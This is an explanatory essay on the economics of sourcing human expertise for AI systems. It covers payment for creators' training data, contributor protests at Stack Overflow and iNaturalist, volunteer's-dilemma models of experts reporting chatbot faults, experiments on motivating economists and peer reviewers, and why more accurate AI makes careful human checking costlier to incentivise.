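When the two creators are paid for their data, both earn more but lose most of their customers, even though the AI is no better and no cheaper. They lose customers because their own images become more expensive. Without payment for data, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs. If she left, the AI would lose her data and the marketplace would earn less, so the marketplace keeps the price of the creators' images low enough for her to find customers. Once a share of AI revenue covers her costs, the marketplace no longer needs her to sell anything, so it raises that price, and most of the creators' remaining customers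 switch to the AI.

This hurts customers, whose gain from their purchases, after subtracting the price, falls from about $6,200 to about $280. The marketplace also loses in this example, so it would pay for data only if the law required it. When creators' costs are higher, the marketplace can prefer to pay, because keeping the weaker creator in business through sales becomes too expensive.

As the AI improves, the difference between paying creators for their data and not paying them grows. If creators aren't paid, the marketplace charges more for AI images, but the creators' sales don't change. If they are paid, the marketplace moves more customers to the AI until neither creator sells anything, while the creators' incomes from data keep rising. However, if the AI is hard to steer and prompting it takes enough effort, the weaker creator gets some customers back.

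Dividing the money between the creators by each one's contribution to the AI's quality would move about $2,080 from the weaker creator to the stronger one, with no change in prices or customers. But a creator whose data improves the AI very little might then earn too little to stay. An equal split would keep her, but the stronger creator would earn less.

This is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' finding that people who sell their own data can all end up poorer. The two settings differ mainly in the effect of one refusal. In the marketplace, the AI needs both creators' data to earn anything at the going prices, so each refusal is costly. In the workplace example, Ben's data replaces Ana's, so a refusal costs the firm nothing. The creators also receive a fixed share of all AI revenue as a group, which is closer to joint ownership, whereas Ana has to bargain over the little that her own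 data adds.

Cullen and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for a large pool of interchangeable contractors, who would probably gain little from bargaining separately. A better deal might also leave contributors dependent on the marketplace. In Luo and colleagues' model, the weaker creator earns nearly fifteen times as much as she would without payment for data, but she has no customers to fall back on if the marketplace later cuts her share. Luo and colleagues also leave open whether creators in her position would keep producing new work. Both results come from mathematical models, so the direction of the effects deserves more attention than their size.

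### What happened when contributors withdrew their consent

In both models, contributors gain bargaining power if they can withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues point out that a platform with permanent rights to past work has less reason to keep its creators happy. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had such rights when it made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024.

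Stack Overflow (2024) announced that OpenAI would use its content to improve AI models and would credit the community within ChatGPT. Stack Overflow said the partnership would help it keep investing in features for the community, but did not mention paying the people who had written the answers.

Some Stack Overflow users tried to take back their work after the site's deal with OpenAI. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* describes a designer at Epic Games who replaced highly rated answers with a protest message. The original text was back within an hour, and Stack Overflow suspended the designer for seven days. Editing was protesters' main option because users could not delete the posts, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*.

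The company relied on its terms of service, under which contributors license everything they post "perpetually and irrevocably". In ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, called the protesters' behaviour unacceptable and put their number in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. That comparison understates the protest, since most visitors to such a site only read, and a few hundred prolific experts could matter far more than a few hundred typical users. Still, the protesters had already licensed their old answers irrevocably, so they could withhold only new ones.

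Reddit made similar deals, but its contributors had more power because it needed their future work. Reddit did not try to punish protesters, and ABC News observes that it could not easily have done so, because volunteer moderators have so much say over its forums.

Stack Overflow is still in the data licensing business. It had deals with Google and OpenAI by July 2024, and the site that carries its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) advertises "Stack Data Licensing" to AI developers. But Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) reports that users asked only 1,304 new questions in July 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014, and blames AI assistants and the site's strict moderation. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community rejects predictions of its demise and argues that people have only changed how they get to the knowledge. The licensing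 business can survive on old answers for a while, but it will have nothing new to sell if people stop writing them.

iNaturalist, a non-profit site where volunteers photograph wild plants and animals and identify each other's finds, had a related dispute in 2025. It announced a grant from Google's charitable arm to develop generative AI tools that would help explain how to tell species apart. Many volunteers objected, and some deleted their accounts. Deleting an iNaturalist account also removes the identifications that its owner made for other people, so a departing expert can undo years of help to strangers. These volunteers had a much stronger threat than Stack Overflow's users did. Carrying it out, however, would hurt other volunteers and the scientists who use the records more than it would hurt Google.

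### Sharing questions instead of selling answers

A forum could also bargain over future work without asking for money. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) propose that AI providers send forums the questions their models struggle with. The forum would publish the ones it liked, its experts would answer them in public, and the provider could learn from the answers. The forum would get interesting questions and regain some of its lost traffic.

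Fono and colleagues exclude payment for two reasons. Volunteers might stop writing answers if they saw the forum earning money from their unpaid work, and a forum that depended on an AI company's money might start serving the company's interests. Each side also keeps some information private. The provider sends only a small part of its list, since the full list would reveal where its model is weak, and the forum does not disclose how it chooses.

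They simulated a year of weekly exchanges with about 396,000 real questions from five Stack Exchange communities, including Stack Overflow and its sister sites for mathematics and English. Each week the provider could send up to 100 questions, and the forum could publish up to 50. Three small open models stood in for the provider. They measured a question's value to the provider by its perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts the text, and its value to the forum by its number of views.

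The two values were almost uncorrelated (−0.06 on average), so a provider that sent its most puzzling questions did badly because the forum rejected many of them. A provider did better when it used the forum's past decisions to estimate each question's chance of acceptance, then multiplied that by the question's perplexity.

| Provider's strategy | Share of the ideal value, provider | Share of the ideal value, forum |
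|---|---|---|
| Send random questions | 14–16% | about 37% |
| Send the most puzzling questions | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Also estimate what the forum will accept | 51–63% | 58–70% |

The ideal is what each side could get if both shared all their information. Fono and colleagues took the best result for each side separately, but no single arrangement could deliver both results, so the percentages are somewhat too low.

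The simulation shows that two parties with different aims and private information could find questions that suit them both, but not that experts would answer them. It used only questions that people had already posted, and no one wrote a new answer. Views are also a poor substitute for answers, and a model may have trouble with a question because it is badly written. Volunteers who happily help a stuck student may feel differently about helping a company fix its product, especially as they have no say in the exchange unless the forum gives them one.

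Stack Overflow is already trying something similar. According to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026), AI coding agents can now search a collection of verified solutions and add their own, with checks that rely partly on human users' reputations. One difference is that these agents supply knowledge as well as questions.

### Terms to settle before work starts

A contractor's one good opportunity to bargain usually comes before handing anything over. Suppose a cardiologist is about to write 50 rubrics for a training platform. The contract should first name the permitted uses. Testing a model is different from training one, and a rubric written for a tool that advises patients may be wrong for a tool that advises emergency doctors. Naming the uses would also ease the worry, found in Song and colleagues' experiment, about knowledge being used out of context.

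A right of withdrawal is worth little once a developer has trained a model on the rubrics. The cardiologist could instead ask the developer to wait, say, 30 days after delivery before training on a rubric, so that she has time to withdraw it. A licence that expires after two years would protect her for longer. After it expired, the developer could keep the models it had already trained but would need her agreement to use the rubrics in new ones. That would give her some of the power that the creators in Luo and colleagues' work have and Stack Overflow's contributors lacked. The developer would have to track which rubrics went into which model, so it will probably resist such a licence for cheap, routine work.

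The contract needs a separate term for reuse by other clients. The platform can pay the cardiologist one fee and sell the same 50 rubrics to five developers, just as Stack Overflow made deals with both Google and OpenAI. She could ask for another fee for each new client and for the right to refuse some of them, such as a company that sells to her hospital. A platform that wants unrestricted resale can offer a higher price at the start.

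A share in later value is attractive mainly to small groups. If a developer put 1% of a product's $100 million revenue into a pool for 30,000 contractors, each would get about $33. The same pool would give 50 specialists $20,000 each. Contractors who bargain separately are unlikely to get even the $33, because each person's data adds so little to everyone else's. The platform would do better to set the whole group's share and the rule for dividing it in advance, and to let an outside accountant check the revenue. A cardiologist with thousands of possible replacements should usually take a higher hourly rate instead of a share.

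## Asking experts to contribute when each could leave it to others

A cardiologist with thousands of possible replacements has little bargaining power and an easy excuse for not volunteering. If she notices that a medical chatbot recommends too much of a heart drug for patients with weak kidneys, she can assume that another cardiologist will report it, and the others can assume the same. These doctors have no valuable knowledge to protect and would all like the developer to fix the fault, but each would rather someone else spent the evening writing it up.

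### Why a fault that many experts notice may go unreported

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) described this kind of situation as a game. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member volunteers, and a second volunteer adds nothing. Volunteers give something up, but less than each member gains when somebody acts. A member who knew what the others would do would therefore volunteer if none of them did, and otherwise stay out.

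Suppose ten cardiologists have noticed the wrong dose. A useful report takes an hour, which is worth $100 to each of them. A fix is worth $500 to each, because their patients use the chatbot and they have to correct what it told them. Any one of them could save $100 by staying silent if the others were certain to report, or gain $400 by reporting if no one else would. They are all alike and can't talk to each other, so the only stable outcome in which they all behave the same way is for each to report with some probability. At that probability, reporting and staying silent must be equally good, because otherwise they would all choose the better one.

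A cardiologist who reports ends up with $400 whatever the others do. One who stays silent gets $500 if at least one of the other nine reports, and nothing if none does. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a report from the others is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that all nine stay silent. That 20% is c/b, the cost of reporting divided by the benefit. For nine people acting independently to be silent together 20% of the time, each must be silent about 84% of the time. The tenth is silent 84% of the time too, so the chance that nobody reports is 0.2 × 0.84, or about 17%. For n experts the formula is

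P(nobody reports) = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

| Experts who could report | Each one reports, c/b = 0.2 | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.2 | Each one reports, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 68% | 3% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 2.3% | 10% |

A single expert would always report, because she would know that nobody else could. With a ratio of 0.2, the developer gets about 1.6 reports on average whether two experts know about the fault or a hundred do. Sometimes three people report the same fault, and sometimes nobody does. The chance to free-ride doesn't help the experts either, since each gains $400 on average, the same as she would by always reporting. If they could agree on one reporter, that person would still gain $400 and the other nine would gain $500 each.

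Halving the hour that a contribution takes, for instance with a form that attaches the faulty conversation automatically, cuts the risk that none of ten experts contributes from 17% to 8%. In theory, a bounty worth half an hour of an expert's time would have the same effect.

The formula assumes that all experts have the same costs and benefits, know how many there are, decide without seeing what the others do, and care only about their own gain. It also assumes that one report is enough, although a developer may ignore the first complaint and act on the fifth. The assumption most likely to fail is that a fix is worth more to each expert than the cost of reporting. A cardiologist whose patients never use the chatbot gains nothing except the satisfaction of protecting strangers. If that is worth less to her than an hour of her time, she won't report the fault even if she is the only one who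 knows about it.

### How well the prediction holds up

In laboratory experiments, the formula predicts individual behavior better than group outcomes. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts. But cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew, although the formula predicts they should become more common.

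Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices, which has a much larger effect in a large group. In the table, each of 100 experts reports 1.6% of the time, and the chance that no one reports is 20%. If that rate rose to 5% because a few people are conscientious or have free time, the chance that no one reports would fall to 0.6%.

Other work also gives reasons to doubt the exact numbers, so the 17% is not a forecast for any real group of ten cardiologists. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once, in groups of three to about a hundred. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not rise or fall steadily with group size. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) added to the theory the assumption that people dislike not knowing how likely the others are to act. In that version,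 adding people to a small group can make a volunteer less likely, but a large enough group is certain to have one.

In the study closest to AI feedback work, *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) found no effect of group size on willingness to volunteer. They hired more than 2,000 people on a German platform to check online comments for hate speech. Each person rated 30 comments for €0.90, which took about 15 minutes on average. The researchers then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate 30 more. If at least one member agreed, everyone on the team got another €0.90.

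| Who gets the second €0.90 | Share who volunteered |
|---|---|
| Nobody; the second batch is unpaid | 27% |
| Everyone, if one member of a team of 3, 30 or 300 volunteers | 51–55% |
| Only the person who does the work | 68% |

The workers did free-ride a little. When the bonus depended on them alone, 68% agreed to do the job, compared with 53% when a teammate could earn it for them. But they volunteered about as often in a team of 300 as in a team of three, so in the large team more than 150 people offered to do a job that needed one. Afterwards, 93% remembered the size of the team correctly, so they hadn't overlooked it.

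Workers who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of free-riding. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to seem lazy, to themselves or to an employer, when they think others are helping. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, though, and some people may have assumed that everyone else was like them.

The purpose of the work may also matter. In a follow-up with 338 people, half learned just before deciding that researchers would use the ratings, and half that nobody would. When nobody would use the ratings, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30, which fits the theory. When researchers would use them, 73% and 64% volunteered, a gap small enough to be chance. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that people think less about what their teammates will do when the work has a purpose. This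 is plausible, but with only about 85 people in each group, the difference between the 17-point and 9-point gaps could easily be chance too.

### Why a smaller audience can mean less work

When the government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in mainland China, contributors elsewhere could still edit it but lost a large part of their community. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) found that these contributors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, whereas free-riding theory suggests that people should work harder when there are fewer others to rely on.

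The block removed people who might have written the missing articles, which made each remaining contributor's work more necessary. But it also removed people who would have read or noticed that work, which made it less rewarding. Someone who would spend three hours on a page for 5,000 readers might not do so for 500. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop in contributions to this loss of social benefits, which must have outweighed any increase in effort from having fewer people to rely on.

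The loss of readers may not be the whole explanation, because contributors also lost the people they worked with. Losing a few regular collaborators could discourage an editor more than losing thousands of anonymous readers. In *Network Positions and Contributions to Online Public Goods*, Zhang and Wang used the same block to study the network that forms when people edit the same articles. They found that an editor's place in that network influenced how much she contributed and where she put her effort.

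This result is compatible with the volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann's game uses one number, n, for both the people who could do the work and the people who benefit from it, but these are often different groups. A million patients may use a chatbot that only a few hundred cardiologists are able to correct. The developer can ask one cardiologist for help and tell her about the million patients.

### What economists did when asked

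In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of asking experts to contribute. Between May and December 2016, they e-mailed 3,974 academic economists with at least five papers each in RePEc, an online archive of economics research. The subject line named the economist's own field, and the e-mail asked for 10 to 20 minutes of comments on a few Wikipedia articles in that field.

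The researchers randomly varied two things, which made six versions of the e-mail. Every e-mail mentioned that an average Wikipedia article gets 426 views a month, and half added that the chosen articles each got more than 1,000. About a third of the e-mails said that the articles might cite the economist's own research. Another third said this and also promised public thanks on a page for Wikipedia's economics editors.

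The table shows how the 3,346 economists who opened the e-mail responded. The rest of each group did not answer. The data come from the electronic companion by Chen, Farzan and colleagues.

| What the e-mail offered | Said yes, average readership | Said no, average readership | Said yes, high readership | Said no, high readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 44.8% | 31.1% | 44.9% | 28.8% |
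| Articles might cite their work | 49.0% | 24.7% | 51.3% | 22.7% |
| The same, plus public thanks | 47.8% | 26.1% | 49.6% | 22.5% |

The best version raised agreement from 45% to 51%, an increase of 13% but only six percentage points. Even that increase was not statistically significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The citation line may still have had an effect, however. About 49% of those in the four groups that read it agreed, compared with 45% of the others. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

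That calculation comes after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than one the researchers had committed to in advance. The analysis plan that Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2018) set out in *Motivating Contributions to Public Information Goods* is not much of a safeguard either, because they dated it sixteen months after the experiment ended.

Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020) also changed their explanation of why the citation line worked. A draft of *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* treated a likely citation as a personal benefit, while the published version treats the same line as a signal that the article matches the economist's expertise. Both explanations could easily be true, since people like seeing their name and being asked about something they know. Promising public thanks as well did not raise agreement further, which fits the second explanation slightly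 better. But probably few economists care about thanks on a page meant for Wikipedia editors, so we can learn little from the experiment about more valuable kinds of credit.

Of the 1,603 economists who said yes, only 512 (32%) commented on an article, or 13% of everyone the researchers e-mailed. None of the six versions of the invitation had a significant effect on actual contributions. The wording of a request can therefore persuade more experts to agree without increasing contributions, and a developer who tests invitations by counting replies may choose the wrong one.

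### Matching the task to the expert

An article's similarity to the economist's own research did predict the work. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the article's words with those in the abstract of one of the economist's papers. Suppose an abstract uses "auction" three times and "bidder" four times. An article that uses "auction" four times and "bidder" three times scores 0.96 out of 1. One that uses "auction" three times and "inflation" four times scores 0.36, and one with no words in common scores 0. The full method compares every word this way.

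Among economists who had agreed to help, those whose match was one standard deviation better wrote comments about 18% longer. Trained students also rated these comments higher on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings had some connection to usefulness, since Wikipedia's editors were about 10 percentage points more likely to use a comment for each extra point.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect of matching with a formula. An expert chooses her amount of work, y, to make this total as large as possible:

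v(n)·f(Y) + w(n)·y + r·(T − y) − c(y)/m

The first term is the value she puts on the article, which depends on the number of readers, n, and on everyone's combined work, Y. The second is what she gets personally from contributing, such as visibility. In the third, T is her available time and r is what that time is worth to her elsewhere. The last term is the effort of contributing, c(y), divided by the match, m, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 being a perfect match. If m is 0.5, the same comment takes twice the effort it would with a perfect match.

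Matching may motivate experts as well as save them effort. University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content* (2024) adds that experts enjoy reading about their own subject, want the public to see it described accurately, and like feeling competent. In the volunteer's dilemma, a good match can both lower c and raise b.

The researchers did not assign good and bad matches at random, so articles that fit an economist's work well may also have been easier to criticise, which weakens the evidence on matching. Better evidence of cause and effect comes from SuggestBot, a program that recommends articles to Wikipedia editors based on what they have edited before. According to Chen and colleagues, its personal suggestions led to nearly four times as many edits as random suggestions did.

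The formula also predicts that a larger readership increases contributions, yet mentioning 1,000 views instead of 426 made no difference. This doesn't contradict Zhang and Zhu, because the Chinese contributors lost readers and colleagues they already had, while the economists only read a number in an e-mail from strangers. And 1,000 views may not sound much more impressive than 426.

Prominent economists agreed to contribute about as often as others, even though their time is worth more. Those whose abstracts had the most views were about 10 percentage points more likely to refuse than those whose abstracts had the fewest, but about 13 points less likely to ignore the e-mail. The prominent economists who commented also wrote longer and better comments. A recruiter who assumes that well-known experts are too busy will therefore miss some of the best contributors.

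### Why so few psychologists agreed

Two of the same researchers, Farzan and Kraut, had much less success with psychologists. They e-mailed 9,532 members of a professional society to ask them to review Wikipedia articles, and only 2% responded positively. The e-mails differed in what they said about who had already done the work and who would benefit from it. Chen and colleagues, who mention these unpublished results, suggest that economists responded better because their e-mail named their field in its subject line and first paragraph.

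This is probably part of the explanation, but the two studies also differed in other ways. The 45% excludes everyone who never opened the e-mail, while the 2% seems to include them. Of all the economists the researchers contacted, 40% agreed. These economists had each put at least five papers into a public archive, so they were active researchers with some interest in sharing their work. A professional society's members may include many people who have never published.

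The method of contact could explain much of the rest. To avoid spam filters, the team e-mailed no more than ten economists every four hours, and it sent up to four reminders. If filters caught most of a mass mailing to psychologists, the 2% would be a poor measure of their willingness to help. The economists also had an easy task, since they could read an article on one side of the screen and type comments on the other without learning how to edit Wikipedia.

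The gap of about 38 points shows that a 2% response to one mailing is a poor reason to conclude that a profession won't help. It does not measure the effect of a personal e-mail, because experts were not assigned at random to a personal or a general request.

### Writing the request

A developer who wants someone to check the heart drug answers could email a list of 400 cardiologists, or write to Dr Amara Osei, who has published on dosing in kidney disease. In Diekmann's game, naming one person solves the problem without a penalty. If Osei knows that the others will leave it to her, she does best by reporting, and if the others know that she will report, they do best by not reporting. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational solution only when the players can communicate.

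The theory supports naming one person more strongly than the direct evidence does. Consistent with the theory, 68% of hate speech raters volunteered when they could rely on nobody else, compared with 53% in teams. Hillenbrand and colleagues list Barron and Yechiam's 2002 study of private e-mail requests among experiments that mostly found less volunteering in larger groups. The economists' experiment doesn't test this approach. Its e-mail addressed people by name, but several people could receive the same article, and the e-mail did not tell any of them that they were solely responsible.

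The developer should also give Osei a deadline and have a second person ready to ask in case Osei is on holiday. One expert is enough only for a specific job, such as confirming a dose. A search for unknown faults needs more experts, because ten cardiologists may find ten different faults. The developer can give each cardiologist a separate part to check, such as the advice on heart failure or on care after surgery, so that none of them can assume a colleague is covering it.

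To find Osei, a developer could start with the answers it doubts and search for people who have published on those topics. The economists' e-mails came from a simple program that did the reverse, searching for Wikipedia articles using keywords from each person's recent papers. The e-mail to Osei should explain the choice, perhaps by naming the relevant paper, and link directly to three answers with a comment box beside each. Making the task less tedious may matter more than making it shorter. Raters who found the work tiring or dull volunteered less, while the time they had spent on the first batch made no difference. They gave these opinions after deciding whether to volunteer, though, so some may have been justifying a refusal.

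The developer should also tell Osei who benefits from her comments and what will happen to them. Readership figures alone had no effect on the economists, so a sentence such as "about 3,000 patients a month ask this question" may not be enough. The hate speech study suggests telling her that someone will use the work, if that is true. It also suggests not complaining that nobody else is helping, since people volunteered more when they expected others to volunteer. The developer can tell Osei that other cardiologists are checking their own parts and that this part is hers.

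Someone must then act on what Osei sends. The researchers posted 1,097 of the economists' comments on the discussion pages of the Wikipedia articles, where any editor could use them. Three years later, editors had worked 114 of them, about 10%, into the articles. Some comments were surely not worth using, but the editors may also have faced a volunteer's dilemma, each leaving the work to another. A developer should make one employee responsible for answering Osei, even if the answer is that the model was right.

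Developers should also invite enough experts to allow for those who agree and then do nothing. At the economists' rate of 13%, a developer that wanted comments from 50 experts would have to invite nearly 400. It will have spent very little on most of those who never comment, but its invitations have to be good enough to send to 400 busy people.

### When the request comes from a company

The economists gave their time to a free encyclopedia after university researchers asked them to. A company that sells a chatbot can profit from a correction, and it could have paid someone to find the fault. In the formula, an expert may therefore put a much lower value on the result, even if the chatbot has more users than the encyclopedia article has readers. Song and colleagues' experiment and the protests at Stack Overflow are consistent with this.

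Having a common employer doesn't remove the problem either. Xerox's service engineers shared repair tips through a system called Eureka, which saved the company more than $100 million, according to Chen and colleagues. Many engineers downloaded tips, but only about 20% of them had ever submitted one that passed the system's checks.

Matching and an easy form should help a company as much as they help Wikipedia, because both reduce the effort of contributing. Appeals to the public benefit are less likely to work for a company, though they would be more believable if it published each confirmed fault so that doctors using other chatbots could benefit too. Asking specialists to volunteer for work that stays inside the company is hard to justify when other companies pay them by the hour.

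A developer could measure the difference by randomly assigning experts to receive the same request from either its own address or that of a university or hospital that had agreed to take part. Both versions would have to say who would use the results. If 13% of experts completed the task for the university and 8% for the company, about 600 invitations of each kind would usually be enough to detect the gap. The developer should count finished reviews, because the economists' promises poorly predicted their work.

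## Paying experts so that they do the work with care

Most developers pay the cardiologist instead of asking her to give up an evening. A fee removes much of the volunteer's dilemma, because a cardiologist who leaves the job to a colleague also gives up the fee. But a fee secures her time more reliably than it secures the attention a developer needs from someone who checks an AI's work.

### Whether pay weakens the wish to do good work

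In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also titled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*), Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers rely too heavily on money. They describe a vicious circle in which people paid for small, repetitive tasks come to feel they are working only for the money and look for shortcuts, such as having a chatbot answer for them. The platform responds with more money and tighter control, which gives workers even less reason to care. Wikipedia and Reddit, by contrast, get good contributions without paying contributors.

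The psychology behind this goes back to a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked to draw. Some children expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise, and some got nothing. Once the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one spent less of their free time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse. One explanation is that people work out their motives from what they do, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize is why she draws. Another is that a reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

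The children already drew for fun, so rewards could weaken that motivation. A lawyer who signs up at $400 an hour was not grading model-written contracts for fun beforehand, so there was little enjoyment for the fee to crowd out. The children also drew less after the rewards ended, when a contractor would have left anyway. Santy and colleagues present an argument but no new experiment, and they accept that small rewards can help people get started. Their warning applies best to experts who already contribute unpaid, such as a doctor who reports a chatbot's errors out of concern for patients.

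Pay can also improve the mix of people who take part. In a rating-game experiment by Frey and colleagues, rewards raised the share of players who left ratings from 35% to 70%, and the added raters were less over-optimistic. A developer that collects only unpaid feedback could therefore get ratings that are too favorable. Suppose 35 out of 100 doctors rate a product without pay and give it an average of 4.5 out of 5, while another 35 rate it only if paid and give it an average of 3.5. The unpaid ratings would average half a point higher than all 70 ratings together.

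Programmers who publish free code are a better test of crowding out than contractors, because many did it for years without pay. In May 2019 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, launched Sponsors, which lets companies and individuals pay these programmers. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) followed about 100,000 users before and after the launch. Programmers who signed up started 54% more new projects than comparable users who didn't, although only about a third of them ever got a sponsor. After a first sponsorship, however, programmers started 16% fewer new projects than those still without one. They also reported fewer problems in shared code, while the number of changes they made to code files stayed the same.

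The 54% is probably too high. Conti and colleagues counted everyone who had signed up by June 2022 as a member, and programmers who happened to become more active after 2019 had more reason to sign up. People in the comparison group had been active in early 2018, and some may have been losing interest in the site anyway.

Conti and colleagues interpret the 16% drop as crowding out. The size of the payments doesn't seem to explain it, since nothing changed when GitHub stopped matching sponsors' money. But sponsors often get something in return, such as priority for bug fixes, and that takes time away from new projects. *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* (Medappa, Tunc and Li, 2023) found that sponsored programmers did more maintenance, such as reviewing other people's changes, and about as much new work as before. The programmers also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack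 Overflow, where nobody was paying them.

So the money may have redirected effort more than reduced it. An AI developer that starts paying cardiologists for rubrics should therefore check whether they stop sending the fault reports they used to send for free.

### What happened when journals paid their reviewers

Reviewing a scientific paper is a lot like judging a model's answer, and experts normally do it without pay. In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues tested a fee for reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine*, a journal for intensive-care doctors. For six months from September 2023, the journal alternated every two weeks between ordinary invitations and invitations that offered $250.

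Half of the 414 paid invitations led to a finished review, compared with 42% of the 301 unpaid ones. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Editors gave paid and unpaid reviews the same median score, 75 out of 100, according to *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the same trial. Editors scored only 62% of the reviews, but there is no sign that payment made reviewers careless.

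Paying was an expensive way to get more reviews, though. The journal paid $51,500 for 206 reviews. Without payment, the same invitations would have produced about 175. Each of the 31 or so extra reviews therefore cost roughly $1,650, because most of the money went to people who would have done the work anyway. Unless it was running out of people to ask, the journal could have got the extra reviews by inviting about 75 more doctors to review unpaid.

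*Biology Open* paid reviewers £220 a manuscript, but it also signed them up in advance and paid only for reviews that were on time and good enough. The table compares its 2025 results, from Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*, with those of the medical journal.

| | *Critical Care Medicine*, unpaid | *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | *Biology Open*, unpaid | *Biology Open*, £220 |
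|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
| Accepted reviews that reviewers finished | 88% | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Time taken | 12 days (median, per review) | 11 days (median, per review) | 37.7 working days (average, to first decision) | 5.5 working days (average, to first decision) |

Paid reviewers at *Biology Open* also wrote fewer reports that editors scored as poor. But the journal did not assign manuscripts at random, and its paid reviewers had already agreed to answer quickly, which by itself would raise the acceptance rate. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that some manuscripts went through the old process because no contracted reviewer had the right expertise, and it may have been harder to find any reviewer for those. The fee, the advance agreement and the deadline all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed.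 This may not matter much to a developer, which can copy all three.

The journal had earlier compared two ways of paying reviewers. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes a pilot with 80 reviewers and 20 manuscripts, in which some reviewers received £220 per manuscript and others received a retainer of £600 a quarter for up to three manuscripts. Both groups worked fast, and *Biology Open 2024* gives an average of 4.6 business days to a first decision. But *Fast & Fair peer review*, the pilot's own report, found that paying per manuscript was better value. This is unsurprising, because a retained reviewer costs £200 a review if she gets three manuscripts, £300 if she gets two and £600 if she gets one, and 20 manuscripts were too few to keep 80 reviewers occupied. A retainer makes sense only when a developer has steady work for a specialist or might need her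 at a day's notice.

### Why a better AI makes careful checking more expensive

Someone who pays a cardiologist to check a chatbot's draft answers usually can't tell a careful check from no check at all, whereas an editor can judge a review by reading it. If 99% of the chatbot's drafts are correct, a cardiologist who approves them all unread will be right 99% of the time.

As an AI makes fewer errors, it costs more to motivate people to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company might then delay the better AI, give up on checking and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps the checkers attentive, even if people and AI together would produce the best work.

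In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. In their model, an AI assistant gets a task wrong with probability p. An expert chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and if the AI is wrong, she notices and corrects the error with a probability that rises with her effort. In the simplest case that probability is e, so she catches half of the AI's errors at an effort of 0.5. The burden of her effort is e²/2, so each further bit of effort is more tiring than the last.

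Suppose the developer pays her R dollars for each correct answer. Her answer is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so on average she gains

R · (1 − p + p·e) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the expert's expected pay at the rate R·p and her cost of effort at the rate e. She increases her effort until the two rates are equal, at e = R·p. To keep her effort at 0.5, the developer must pay R = 0.5/p.

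| AI's error rate | Pay needed per correct answer | AI errors she catches in 1,000 answers | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | 50 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | 5 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | 0.5 | $999,500 |

At an error rate of 1%, an expert who never checks anything earns $49.50 per answer on average, and one who catches half the errors earns $49.75. The developer pays almost $50 to create a difference of 25 cents, because the expert earns nearly all of the money on answers the AI got right by itself. The effort of catching half the errors costs the expert only 12.5 cents.

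Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear rule, meaning one that pays a fixed amount for each correct answer, the expected payment needed to keep effort above a given level grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. Checking only a random sample of answers doesn't help, and neither does paying experts to agree with one another. More complicated rules might do better, but under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proven minimum growth for these rules is much slower. For an expert who doesn't mind risk, it is proportional to log(1/p), which only triples as p falls from 10% to 0.1%.

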